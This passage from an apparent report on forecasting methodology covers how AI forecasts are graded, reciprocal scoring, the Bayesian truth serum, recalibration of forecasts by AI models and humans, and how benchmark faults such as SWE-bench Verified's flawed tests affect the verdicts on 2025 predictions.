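| Predictions made in | Hits | Partials | Misses | Partials earn nothing | Partials earn half | Partials earn full credit |
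|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2025 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |

The 2025 predictions were either as good as the previous year's or 30 points worse, depending on how much credit a partially correct prediction gets. Half credit is a compromise, but it can only raise the score, because a prediction that narrowly fails a condition can gain half a point while one that narrowly meets it loses nothing. If 13 of the 33 hits had been equally narrow and each had lost half a point, the overall rate would return to 48%.

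The State of AI Report grades its predictions strictly on timing. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. It graded this a miss, although it happened later. A fuzzy-set adjustment would have given the prediction some credit. Giving none makes sense when the forecast is about a particular year, but it loses some information for readers who want to know whether the forecasters understand the direction of AI.

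These success rates also don't measure calibration, because the predictions don't come with probabilities. A 48% success rate would be poor for events the forecasters thought nearly certain but impressive for events they thought unlikely. The State of AI Report says most of its predictions are about events that rarely happen.

Its grading rules usefully forbid editing the wording of a prediction and require a published reason for each verdict, so that readers can object. The forecasters still grade themselves, though, as the AI Futures Project did with its scenario *AI 2027*. A stronger procedure would define a "partial" verdict before the outcomes are known and give the questions to several outside graders. It would also hide each forecast's author and probability from the graders, since either could influence a close decision.

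Organisers should also measure how often the graders agree, allowing for luck. Suppose two graders each mark 80% of predictions as correct. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the graders achieve. If they agree on 80% of predictions, kappa is

$$\frac{0.80-0.68}{1-0.68}=0.38$$

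which is far less reassuring than 80% sounds. High agreement shows that another pair of similar graders would probably reach the same verdicts. It can't show that the verdicts are right, because graders who all admire the forecaster may agree on the same generous mistakes.

### Reciprocal scoring

Outside graders can't settle a question about 2100, or about how many lives a policy nobody adopted would have saved. With questions about catastrophes, the event itself can also prevent the forecaster from being paid. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of an adviser who will be paid next quarter for estimating a firm's risk of bankruptcy. If the firm fails, nobody pays the adviser, so the adviser does best by reporting a risk of zero.

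*Reciprocal scoring* rewards forecasters without waiting for the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and scoring each person on how well they predict the other group's median. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range risks in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*.

Suppose two teams estimate the chance that a pandemic will kill a billion people by 2100, and Team A's median is 10%. Three members of Team B say 9%, 12% and 30%. Their squared differences from that median are 0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.04, so the organiser can pay them the same day, giving the largest prize to the person who said 9% and the smallest to the person who said 30%.

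The forecasters could all do well by agreeing on any number, even one chosen without effort. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they agree on any of these, nobody gains by changing alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect to reach the same answer by doing it too, they have to do it to win. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* similarly argues that if all the teams expect the others to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on.

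Private information is harder to reward. A forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language may ignore it, expecting the other team to have missed it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams are unlikely to miss much. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that none of them does is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That figure depends heavily on independence. If all 50 use the same search engine, so that either all of them find the article or none do, the chance that they miss it is 90%.

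Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers were known within a month. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten questions about subjects such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group was entered in a lottery regardless of accuracy. The table gives errors in units of the control group's spread, and lower numbers are better.

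| Group | People | Median error, best guesses | Median error, whole distributions | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against the outcomes on best guesses, and slightly but significantly worse on whole distributions. It beat the control group on both measures, although its advantage in average error on best guesses was only 0.12, less than two standard errors. There is good evidence that the prize made people try harder than the control group, but weaker evidence that it can fully replace real outcomes.

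This test is also easier than the one the method would face in practice. Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting the answers of people more skilled than themselves, so they had good reason to treat the panel's answer as the truth. The superforecasters on that panel were competing for accuracy against real outcomes. In a tournament about the year 2100, both groups would consist of similar people, and neither would ever be scored against real outcomes. Skilled forecasters might also be better at colluding.

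### The Bayesian truth serum

The economist Drazen Prelec proposed another method in 2004, the *Bayesian truth serum*. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. People earn points if their own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted, and also for predicting the others accurately. The points for an answer are

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{share of people who gave the answer}}{\text{typical predicted share}}\right)$$

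where the typical prediction is a geometric average.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose a large group of experts must say whether AI will be able to run a company unaided by 2100. They know the evidence is either strong and persuades 60% of experts, or weak and persuades 20%. Before studying it, they think the two are equally likely. An expert who is persuaded then thinks the evidence is strong with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75%, and so expects 50% of the group to say yes. An expert who is not persuaded thinks it is strong with probability 1/3, and expects 33% to say yes.

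If everyone is honest, the results are as follows.

| Evidence | Share who say yes | Typical predicted share | Points for yes | Points for no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 43% | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| Weak | 20% | 36% | −0.59 | 0.24 |

A persuaded expert expects 0.75 × 0.34 + 0.25 × (−0.59) = 0.11 points for honestly saying yes and −0.19 for saying no. An unpersuaded expert expects 0.05 for honestly saying no and −0.28 for saying yes. Both expect to score higher by answering honestly, even if they expect to be in a minority. Simply rewarding people for agreeing with the majority would push the minority to hide its views.

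The result depends on everyone starting with the same beliefs, which Lehmann notes is often untrue in published data. The method also needs a large group and a fixed list of answers, so it can't be used to ask for a probability directly. If other people lie, honesty may no longer be the best response.

The experiments provide more evidence about honesty than about forecasting. Lehmann describes one by Weaver and Prelec in which people making real donations gave away 44% of their earnings. People who only said what they would donate claimed 77% on average, but those told that the scoring rewarded truthful answers claimed 47%. A similar experiment by Barrage and Lee had a weaker result. In that experiment, 40% of students voted for a donation when it was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. Telling students that truthful answers were rewarded lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%.

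In most of these studies, the researchers told participants that honesty would earn the most but didn't explain the scoring, so the results can't show whether the formula itself had any effect. In one exception, Weaver and Prelec gave no such assurance and showed participants their scores after each question. Participants gradually stopped claiming to recognise names that the researchers had invented, which suggests that people can learn to be honest from their scores.

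Explaining the rules can also teach people to cheat. Lehmann describes a test of *peer prediction*, a related method that also rewards people based on others' reports. The researchers displayed the possible payments, and players quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. People who received a flat fee were more truthful. The game made this unusually easy, since players repeated it many times and honesty took no effort.

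Such payments may be most useful to forecasters as a way to encourage effort. In an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, participants had to identify the correct one of two boxes of marbles, and could do unpaid extra work to draw a marble from it. Those who bet on the real answer did the most extra work, those who bet on other participants' answers did less, and those who received a flat fee did the least. The extra draws improved accuracy. In this experiment, participants received a full explanation of the payments, but a marble is reliable evidence of a kind that forecasters of AI rarely have. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods and concluded that there is too little evidence to recommend using them yet in science, policy or business.

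### Biases that everyone shares

Suppose the true chance of some event by 2100 is 40%, but skilled forecasters all lean towards the status quo and the reference group's median is 20%. A forecaster who says 20% receives a perfect reciprocal score, while one who says 40% has a squared miss of 0.04. The objection that reciprocal scoring rewards shared bias rests on four premises:

1. The prize depends only on the distance from the reference group's median.
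2. Taking a median reduces errors that differ between forecasters, but not an error they all share.
3. Skilled forecasters share some errors, because they read the same sources and use the same methods.
4. A forecaster either shares the error or can predict it.

If all four are true, the forecast that earns the highest reward is the truth plus the shared error. The group's median replaces the recorded outcome, so its bias is the measurement bias.

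The first two premises follow from how the method works, but Karger and colleagues dispute the third. They argue that if the reference group has a strong record, expecting it to be biased is a losing strategy. In their mathematical model, each forecaster balances a wish to be right against the prize, and reports a weighted average of their own estimate and what they expect others to say. Karger and colleagues assume that everyone's information is right on average, so the two numbers are the same and the forecaster reports their own estimate. Without that assumption, the numbers can differ. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 40%, expects the others to say 20%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about being right would report 25%.

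A strong record doesn't justify assuming that a reference group is unbiased on every subject. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-range questions about world events, but in the 2022 tournament on existential risks they underestimated progress on all four AI benchmarks. Accuracy on that tournament's short-range questions was almost unrelated to estimates of long-range risk, so the organisers couldn't have used it to pick a less biased reference group.

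The second study by Karger and colleagues shows that forecasters can agree with each other and still be far off. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of Covid, as things stood and under 13 policies or combinations of policies. Working separately, the teams ranked the policies in a similar order for 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But their pooled median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

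If each team's median was close to the pooled one, a forecaster who had correctly predicted 379,000 deaths in 2020 would have lost most of the prize for that question. This shows that agreement between independent teams is weak evidence of accuracy. It doesn't prove that the forecasters had a lasting bias, because the pandemic was a single surprise and the 2020 figure was close to their 75th percentile, within the range they expected.

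The ranking of policies may still be right. Karger and colleagues calculated each policy's effect by subtracting predicted deaths under the policy from predicted deaths without it, so an error that adds the same number to both forecasts cancels out. If both were too low by the same proportion, the estimated number of lives saved would also be too low, but the order of the policies would not change. A shared mistake about one policy would not cancel out. The teams rated a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single measure, whereas several later studies found weak evidence for such orders, although they studied less strict versions.

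Evidence on the fourth premise comes from an anonymous survey after the tournament, in which 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. So deliberate pandering was probably a minor problem. But forecasters who sincerely share the bias don't need to pander, and a survey about honesty would not reveal their bias.

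The Bayesian truth serum has a similar weakness. It rewards answers that are more common than expected, but an answer may be common because a misleading argument has persuaded many people. Scores based only on people's answers can't reveal an error they all share.

At least a few questions need to be settled by real outcomes, and one option is to choose them at random. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule remains proper when multiplied by the chance that someone will check the answer. An organiser who can afford to repeat only one of ten scientific studies can collect forecasts about all ten, then pick one at random to repeat. Forecasters don't know which study will be picked, so they have a reason to be accurate about each. This works for outcomes that are expensive to measure, but not for those that are decades away.

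For distant outcomes, *choice-matching* pairs the long-range question with one that will resolve soon. Lehmann gives the example of asking forecasters what share of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. They earn points for their own accuracy about the milestone and for that of others who gave the same answer about 2100. Someone who doubts fusion should expect other doubters to be right about the milestone, and so should want to be grouped with them.

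Forecasters have to see the two questions as closely linked. In a Warsaw study that paired support for solar panels with donations for planting trees, only 54% of people surveyed thought the two went together, and 25% thought they went in opposite directions. Even a good pair may mislead, because the near-term result tests only the beliefs that bear on both questions. For example, AI can pass a milestone for 2030 on schedule and then stall.

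### Asking what a future panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute tried another approach in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's 2025 announcement, describes a panel of over 300 experts and 60 superforecasters, alongside 1,400 members of the public. As described earlier, the panel forecast how many of its members will call AI progress "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" at the end of 2030. Those members will have seen what happened, so their judgments will be less exposed to a shared forecasting error than the median of another group's guesses. The institute can also score the forecasts against these judgments, which it could not do with a vague scenario alone.

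The dispute was over whether the institute could report the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard illustrated the objection by asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. The true answer will be close to either 0% or 100%. Bouchard reasoned that someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%, and someone who thinks it is 49% likely should answer 0%, so neither answer gives the probability of an eruption.

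That is correct if the penalty is the plain distance from the result. Under a squared penalty, the best answer is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The person who believes 51% should then answer 51%, and the percentage of volcanologists does equal the probability of an eruption. The institute's original reading therefore makes sense, provided that the respondents answer with an average in mind and the future panel is nearly unanimous.

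Unanimity is unlikely on a question about the pace of AI. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, told Bouchard that some people thought AI had already reached the "slow" scenario in 2025, while another commenter found that view baffling. People will probably disagree in 2030 as well.

The previous section's equation for a faulty yes-or-no record applies here too. Let $p$ be the chance of rapid progress, $1-b$ the share of panellists who will call it rapid if it is, and $a$ the share who will call it rapid if it isn't. The expected share of panellists who will call it rapid is $p(1-b)+(1-p)a$, so an answer of 23% can come from very different beliefs about $p$, $a$ and $b$.

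| Share saying "rapid" if it is | Share saying "rapid" if it isn't | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 70% | 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 0% | 46% |

Murphy defended the question by citing research on scoring forecasters against groups, including reciprocal scoring, and at first agreed only to add that each scenario was the "best matching" one. But by 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, and *Introducing LEAP* now has similar wording.

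The revision describes the question accurately, but it can't show which question respondents actually answered. Some may have given their own probability of rapid progress, some the most likely vote, and some an average. Asking separately for a probability and a predicted vote would distinguish these beliefs, and the institute could still score the predicted vote.

The panellists will also be judging a subject they have made forecasts about. Those who predicted rapid progress may be more inclined to see it in 2030. The institute could put the same question to outside experts who haven't seen the forecasts. If the two groups give similar answers, the panellists' forecasts probably didn't influence their verdict much.

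## Correcting a forecast for past bias

Forecasters who find a bias in their record can try *recalibration*, which means adjusting new forecasts by a rule estimated from past errors. Bröcker and Bach define the ideal version, which replaces each forecast with the distribution of outcomes that follow forecasts like it. If it rains on 60% of the days when a forecaster says 80%, the next 80% should become 60%. Few records are long enough to show what follows every possible forecast, so most corrections assume a simple formula and estimate one or two numbers from the record.

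### The main corrections

A *constant shift* subtracts the average past error. For $n$ past forecasts $f_i$ with recorded outcomes $r_i$, a new forecast $f$ becomes

$$f' = f-\hat B, \qquad \hat B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i-r_i)$$

A *multiplier* suits errors that grow with the size of the quantity:

$$f' = mf, \qquad m=\frac{\sum_i r_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

A forecaster's record may not show whether to correct the bias by adding a fixed amount or by multiplying. Suppose someone forecast 10 and 20, and the outcomes were 12.5 and 23.5. Adding 3 to each forecast would have left each one wrong by 0.5, and so would multiplying each by 1.2. But a new forecast of 100 becomes 103 with the first correction and 120 with the second.

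A forecaster with more data can estimate a shift $a$ and a multiplier $b$ together, which gives the corrected forecast $f' = a+bf$. Both come from Mincer and Zarnowitz's regression, described earlier as a test for bias. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) cites their paper as an early source of this correction.

Subtracting a constant from a probability can push it below zero. Most corrections for probabilities therefore use log-odds, $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which have no upper or lower limit. *Logistic recalibration*, also known as *Platt scaling*, is a straight line in log-odds:

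$$\operatorname{logit} p' = a\operatorname{logit} p + b$$

The forecaster picks the $a$ and $b$ that would have given past forecasts the best logarithmic score. A value of $a$ above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%, which helps a forecaster who is too cautious. A value between 0 and 1 pulls them towards 50%, which helps one who is overconfident. The other number, $b$, moves every probability up or down.

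| Stated probability | $a=\sqrt3$, $b=0$ | $a=0.6$, $b=0$ | $a=1$, $b=-0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 21% | 6% |
| 30% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 70% | 81% | 62% | 59% |
| 90% | 98% | 79% | 85% |

Platt scaling with a positive $a$ never changes which of two events the forecaster rates as more likely. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), it improved the Brier score of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.146 to 0.129. The scaling did not change how well the model ranked events that happened above events that didn't, and the human baseline was still much better, at 0.061.

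Forecasters with very few resolved questions can fix $a$ at 1 and choose $b$ so that their average log-odds match the event's historical frequency. If past forecasts average 60% (averaged in log-odds) but such events have happened 40% of the time, a new forecast of 80% becomes 64%. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026) applies this method to forecasts of a share index with 35 years of history. The method could be used after four forecasts, whereas Platt scaling needed 26 known outcomes. It assumes that the historical frequency still applies, which is doubtful for anything changing as fast as AI.

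Intervals that are too narrow need widening. If an 80% interval extends a distance $d$ on either side of a central estimate $c$, the corrected interval is

$$c \pm kd$$

To find $k$, the forecaster divides each past miss by that forecast's $d$. Suppose ten past forecasts give ratios of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.6. Only the five outcomes with ratios below 1 fell inside their intervals. A $k$ of 1.6 would have captured eight of the ten, but it is too small to give the next interval an 80% chance of capturing its outcome. If nothing has changed, a new ratio is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ordered list, so the chance that it is 1.6 or less is 8 in 11, or 73%. A $k$ of 2.0 raises the chance to 9 in 11, or 82%. If the central estimates are also biased, the forecaster should shift them first, or the intervals will have to be wider than necessary.

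### Full and partial correction

When data are few, the average past error is partly luck, and subtracting all of it can do harm. A *partial correction* subtracts only a share $w$ of it:

$$f' = f-w\hat B, \qquad w=\frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2+s^2}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the individual errors, and $\tau$ is the typical size of bias expected before seeing the record, for example from the spread of biases among similar forecasters. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, uses a weight of this form to combine several forecasts of the same event. The same algebra shrinks an estimated bias towards zero.

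Suppose someone has forecast five test scores out of 100, with errors of +12, −4, +9, +1 and +7 points. The average error is +5, the variance is 41.5, and the standard error of the average is 2.9. If $\tau$ is 3 points, then

$$w=\frac{5\times 9}{5\times 9+41.5}=0.52$$

A new forecast of 70 becomes 65 after full correction and 67.4 after partial correction. The better choice depends on the true bias, which the forecaster doesn't know. The table shows how much each choice would add on average to the next forecast's squared error if the weight stayed at 0.52.

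| True bias | No correction | Full correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 8.3 | 2.2 |
| 3 points | 9 | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| 5 points | 25 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| 8 points | 64 | 8.3 | 17.0 |

Partial correction is better than full correction for biases up to about 5 points, and better than no correction for biases above about 1.7. It does badly when the bias is much larger than the forecaster would expect from $\tau$. The choice of $\tau$ therefore matters a great deal with five errors. If $\tau$ were 1 point, the correction would be only 0.5 points, and if it were 10, the correction would be 4.6. With 100 errors of the same variance and a $\tau$ of 3, the weight would be 96%, so partial and full correction would be almost the same.

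Shrinkage also helps when a forecaster's bias differs between subjects. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) estimates Platt scaling's two parameters once for all questions and again for each group of questions, then takes a weighted average. The group's own estimate gets a weight of $n/(n+50)$, where $n$ is the number of resolved questions in the group, and the shared estimate gets the rest, so a group with ten resolved questions has a weight of about 17% on its own estimate.

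### When a correction helps

The argument for subtracting a past bias from a new forecast has three premises:

1. The past gap was forecast bias and not measurement bias.
2. The bias will persist.
3. The new forecast doesn't already allow for it.

If all three are true and the estimate of the bias is good enough, the correction improves the forecast on average. Each can fail.

In the earlier example of office tasks, the forecast of 60% was right, but a poor test recorded 40%. The 20-point gap was measurement bias, so subtracting it from the next forecast would add an error and mislead an employer deciding how many people to hire. Someone who only had to predict the next result of the same test should still subtract the 20 points. If we know only a range for the measurement bias, we can still use it to correct the forecast. For example, if that range implies that the forecast was 5 to 15 points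 too high, subtracting 10 points leaves a bias of at most 5 points in either direction.

A bias may also disappear when the forecaster changes. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that forecasts with AI models and news searches. The models' forecasts were too close to 50%. For example, one model put the chance that a swimming record would last another month at 98%, then lowered it to 97% to allow for unknown risks. Platt scaling with $a=\sqrt3$, taken from earlier research, improved the average Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

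A year later, Alur and a different group of colleagues tried the same correction on forecasts by a newer model, GPT-5.1, and the Brier score got worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542 (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*). Both the model and the questions had changed, so the comparison doesn't show why the correction stopped working. If events given a 70% chance already happen 70% of the time, the correction is unnecessary, and raising the forecast to 81% adds about 0.013 to the expected Brier score.

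*Double correction* happens when someone adjusts a forecast for a bias the forecaster has already corrected. Suppose a forecaster's past predictions were 10 points too high. This year the forecaster would have said 60%, but remembers the record and says 50%, which is right. An organiser who knows the record, but doesn't know the forecaster has already adjusted for it, subtracts another 10 points and publishes 40%, which is 10 points too low.

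Forecasters may also remove only part of the bias themselves. If the old bias was $B$ and the forecaster has removed a share $u$ of it, the remaining bias is $(1-u)B$. Subtracting the full $B$ then leaves a bias of $-uB$, which is larger in size than the bias before the correction whenever $u$ is more than a half. An organiser can avoid this problem by asking for two forecasts, one from before the forecaster allows for past errors and one from after, and basing the correction on past forecasts of the same kind as the one being corrected.

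Murphy found signs that forecasts need less correction when they already include a good outside estimate. In preliminary tests on the AI model Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling raised accuracy by 1.48 points on a 100-point scale when the model worked without the crowd's forecast, and by 0.72 points when it had that forecast. Using the crowd's forecast had probably already removed some of the model's bias.

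### Testing on other forecasts

A correction almost always looks good on the forecasts used to estimate it, because it is partly fitted to their noise. The five errors above have a mean squared error of 58.2. Subtracting their average of 5 points lowers it to 33.2, an apparent improvement of 43%. For a fairer test, the forecaster can correct each forecast using only the other four errors. The forecast that was 12 points too high then gets a correction of 3.25 points instead of 5. The mean squared error becomes 51.9, an improvement of 11%. Partial correction, recalculated in the same way, gives 52.5, so five errors are too few to show whether full or partial correction is better.

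With more data, the forecaster can fit the correction on one half and score it on the other, then swap the halves. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) does this, so no case is scored with a correction that was fitted to it. If the forecaster compares several corrections and keeps the best, the final score should come from a third set of forecasts, because choosing the best one is another way of fitting noise. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) uses separate samples for building the model, fitting the correction and scoring the result.

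To test whether the bias persists, the forecaster has to fit the correction on earlier outcomes and score it on later forecasts. Splitting the forecasts into random halves doesn't test this, because both halves come from the same period. Related questions should also stay on the same side of the split. Murphy warns that some of his results may be optimistic because he left out one forecast at a time, while other forecasts on the same underlying question stayed in the data used for fitting.

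A correction can also fail to carry over to other kinds of question. Alur and colleagues started with uncorrected forecasts that had a Brier score of 0.1140. When they fitted Platt scaling to the same questions they tested it on, leaving out each one as they scored it, the score fell to 0.1071. When they fitted it to a different set, the score was 0.1104, a little over half the improvement. *Isotonic regression* allows any rule that keeps forecasts in the same order, and this greater flexibility gives it more ways to fit noise. It scored 0.1097 and 0.1134 in the same two tests.

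### Evidence from AI forecasting systems

In May 2026 Metaculus published *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a summary of 11 of its own analyses. One of these applied Platt scaling to forecasts that AI bots had made in its tournaments in the first two quarters of 2025. Their Brier scores improved by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions (p < 0.001 for both). According to Wilson and Bash, 34 bot makers competed in the first tournament on 424 questions, some of them numerical. The bots couldn't have looked up the answers, because they forecast real events before anyone knew the outcomes.

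An improvement of 0.016 is worth having, since a forecaster would gain as much by removing a bias of nearly 13 percentage points from every forecast (0.126² is about 0.016). Metaculus doesn't state in the summary whether it scored the correction on questions it hadn't used for fitting. If it used the same questions, the gain on new ones would probably be smaller.

Later evidence is less favourable. Murphy found no clear overall gain from recalibrating forecasts by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model than those in the 2025 tournaments. When Metaculus surveyed bot makers after its spring 2026 tournament, it found that bots that pushed their forecasts away from 50% tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.30 across 41 bots. Metaculus tested 33 features, so this correlation could easily be chance, and the makers of weaker bots may have been more likely to try the adjustment. Still, together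 with the GPT-5.1 result, it is a good reason to test a correction from an older system before using it on a new one.

Recalibrating only one side can also make a comparison unfair. Metaculus describes one system whose Brier score on 177 questions improved from 0.0999 to 0.0934 after Platt scaling, just ahead of the human crowd's 0.0952, but nobody had recalibrated the crowd's forecasts. Alur and colleagues made a fairer comparison by applying the correction to superforecasters as well. The superforecasters' best value of $a$ was 1.72, so as a group they had also been too cautious.

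### Repairing the cause

Some forecasters object that a correction doesn't fix the mistake that caused the bias. In the earlier example, someone mistook exponential growth for linear growth and made one forecast that was 22 hours too low and another that was 240 hours too low. No single shift could correct both, but switching to exponential growth would. Other kinds of mistakes don't follow any formula. Metaculus reports that one bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a mix-up over units, and no shift or multiplier estimated from its other forecasts would have fixed that.

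Yuan and colleagues offer some evidence that looking at the reasoning behind a forecast helps correct it. They asked an AI system related questions, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% and by at least 5%. The second event can't be more likely than the first, but AI systems often give answers that imply it is. A second model then read all the forecasts with their reasoning and revised the probabilities. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% when the second model saw the forecasts without the reasoning. Averaging ten runs of the original system improved the score by 6.6%, which was not significantly worse than the full method. The method uses more information to adjust the forecasts, but it doesn't fix the system that produced them.

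Defenders of correction can reply that forecasters can't repair a fault they haven't found. A forecaster who has been about 5 points too high for 50 forecasts can lower later ones to compensate, without knowing whether the cause was optimism, a poor choice of sources or ten small mistakes. Repairing only the faults that are easy to find can even increase the bias. If one fault adds 10 points and another subtracts 8, the forecasts are 2 points too high, and fixing only the first leaves them 8 points too low.

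Capping extreme probabilities protects even against faults that have never happened before. Murphy's system, for example, doesn't submit probabilities below 2% or above 98%. Under the logarithmic score, lowering a forecast from 99.9% to 98% reduces the score by about 0.02 if the event happens and raises it by about 3.0 if it doesn't. The cap therefore improves the average score if such forecasts are wrong more than about once in 160 times. In practice the benefit is uncertain. Among the winners of Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, bots with caps tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.48, but Metaculus found no relationship the following spring.

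Repair and correction can be combined, but the repair should come first, because it changes the model's bias and a correction estimated from the old errors may no longer apply. An AI system's owner can get a new set of errors by running the repaired version on past questions, as long as the system doesn't know the answers. Human forecasters who change their method have to wait for new outcomes, because they already know the old ones. While they have few errors from the new method, a partial correction is safer than a full one.

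## Forecasts of AI benchmark scores and time horizons

Forecasts of benchmark scores resolve within about a year, so forecasters can soon see whether a correction helped. The survey of forecasts for 2025 mentioned earlier is a good place to start because its organisers published the forecasts, the results and many details of how they settled each question.

### The forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents, who could skip any question. Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, thinks the respondents were probably more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, and the organisers updated some of the starting figures.

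| Question for the end of 2025 | Best at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (problems in real software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
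| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

On RE-Bench, the code that the AI starts with scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue times 12.

The four forecasts of percentage scores were 6.6 points too low on average, with a standard error of about 6 points, so they show no clear bias. Adding 6.6 points to each would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but doubled the error on SWE-bench Verified.

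Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these intervals contained the result, close to the ideal 80%. On revenue, only 58% did. Each percentage is based on more than a hundred people, but they all forecast the same event, so the survey provides at most seven tests of calibration.

### How measurement changes the verdict

Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%, so the 60% forecast was too low by 12.6 points rather than 6.3. A July update to OSWorld also altered most of its tasks, and about 10% of tasks depend on live web pages, so the scores from 2024 and 2025 don't measure quite the same thing.

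The RE-Bench question covered all seven of the benchmark's tasks, but the result of 1.13 comes from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on only five. Its overall score would have been 0.98 if it had averaged 0.6 on the other two tasks, or 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5. The forecast of 1.1 could therefore have been slightly too high or slightly too low. Stronger models might also have scored higher if someone had tested them.

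SWE-bench Verified has the most serious faults. It contains 500 problems from real software projects, and automatic tests check whether an AI has solved each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the problem didn't mention, and others checked for features that it didn't describe.

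That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. An AI that solved every sound problem and no faulty ones would score 84%, so a forecast of 88% could hardly have come true unless the AI also solved some faulty problems. The best model scored 80.9%, which is about 404 problems. If all of these were among the 418 with no known fault, the model solved 97% of the sound problems, and 88% was too low as a forecast of coding ability.

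However, models did solve some of the faulty problems. Epoch AI found that 87% of the 500 had been solved by at least one model, so at least 17 of the 82 must have been solved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning drew on release notes that revealed the missing detail. If the best model also solved 31 faulty problems, it solved 89% of the sound ones, almost exactly the forecast.

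Other errors make the scores too high. OpenAI showed that models from three companies could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions from memory. METR (2026) asked maintainers of three of the software projects to review solutions that had passed the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. The survey's forecast of the score was 7 points too high, but nobody can say whether it overestimated coding ability.

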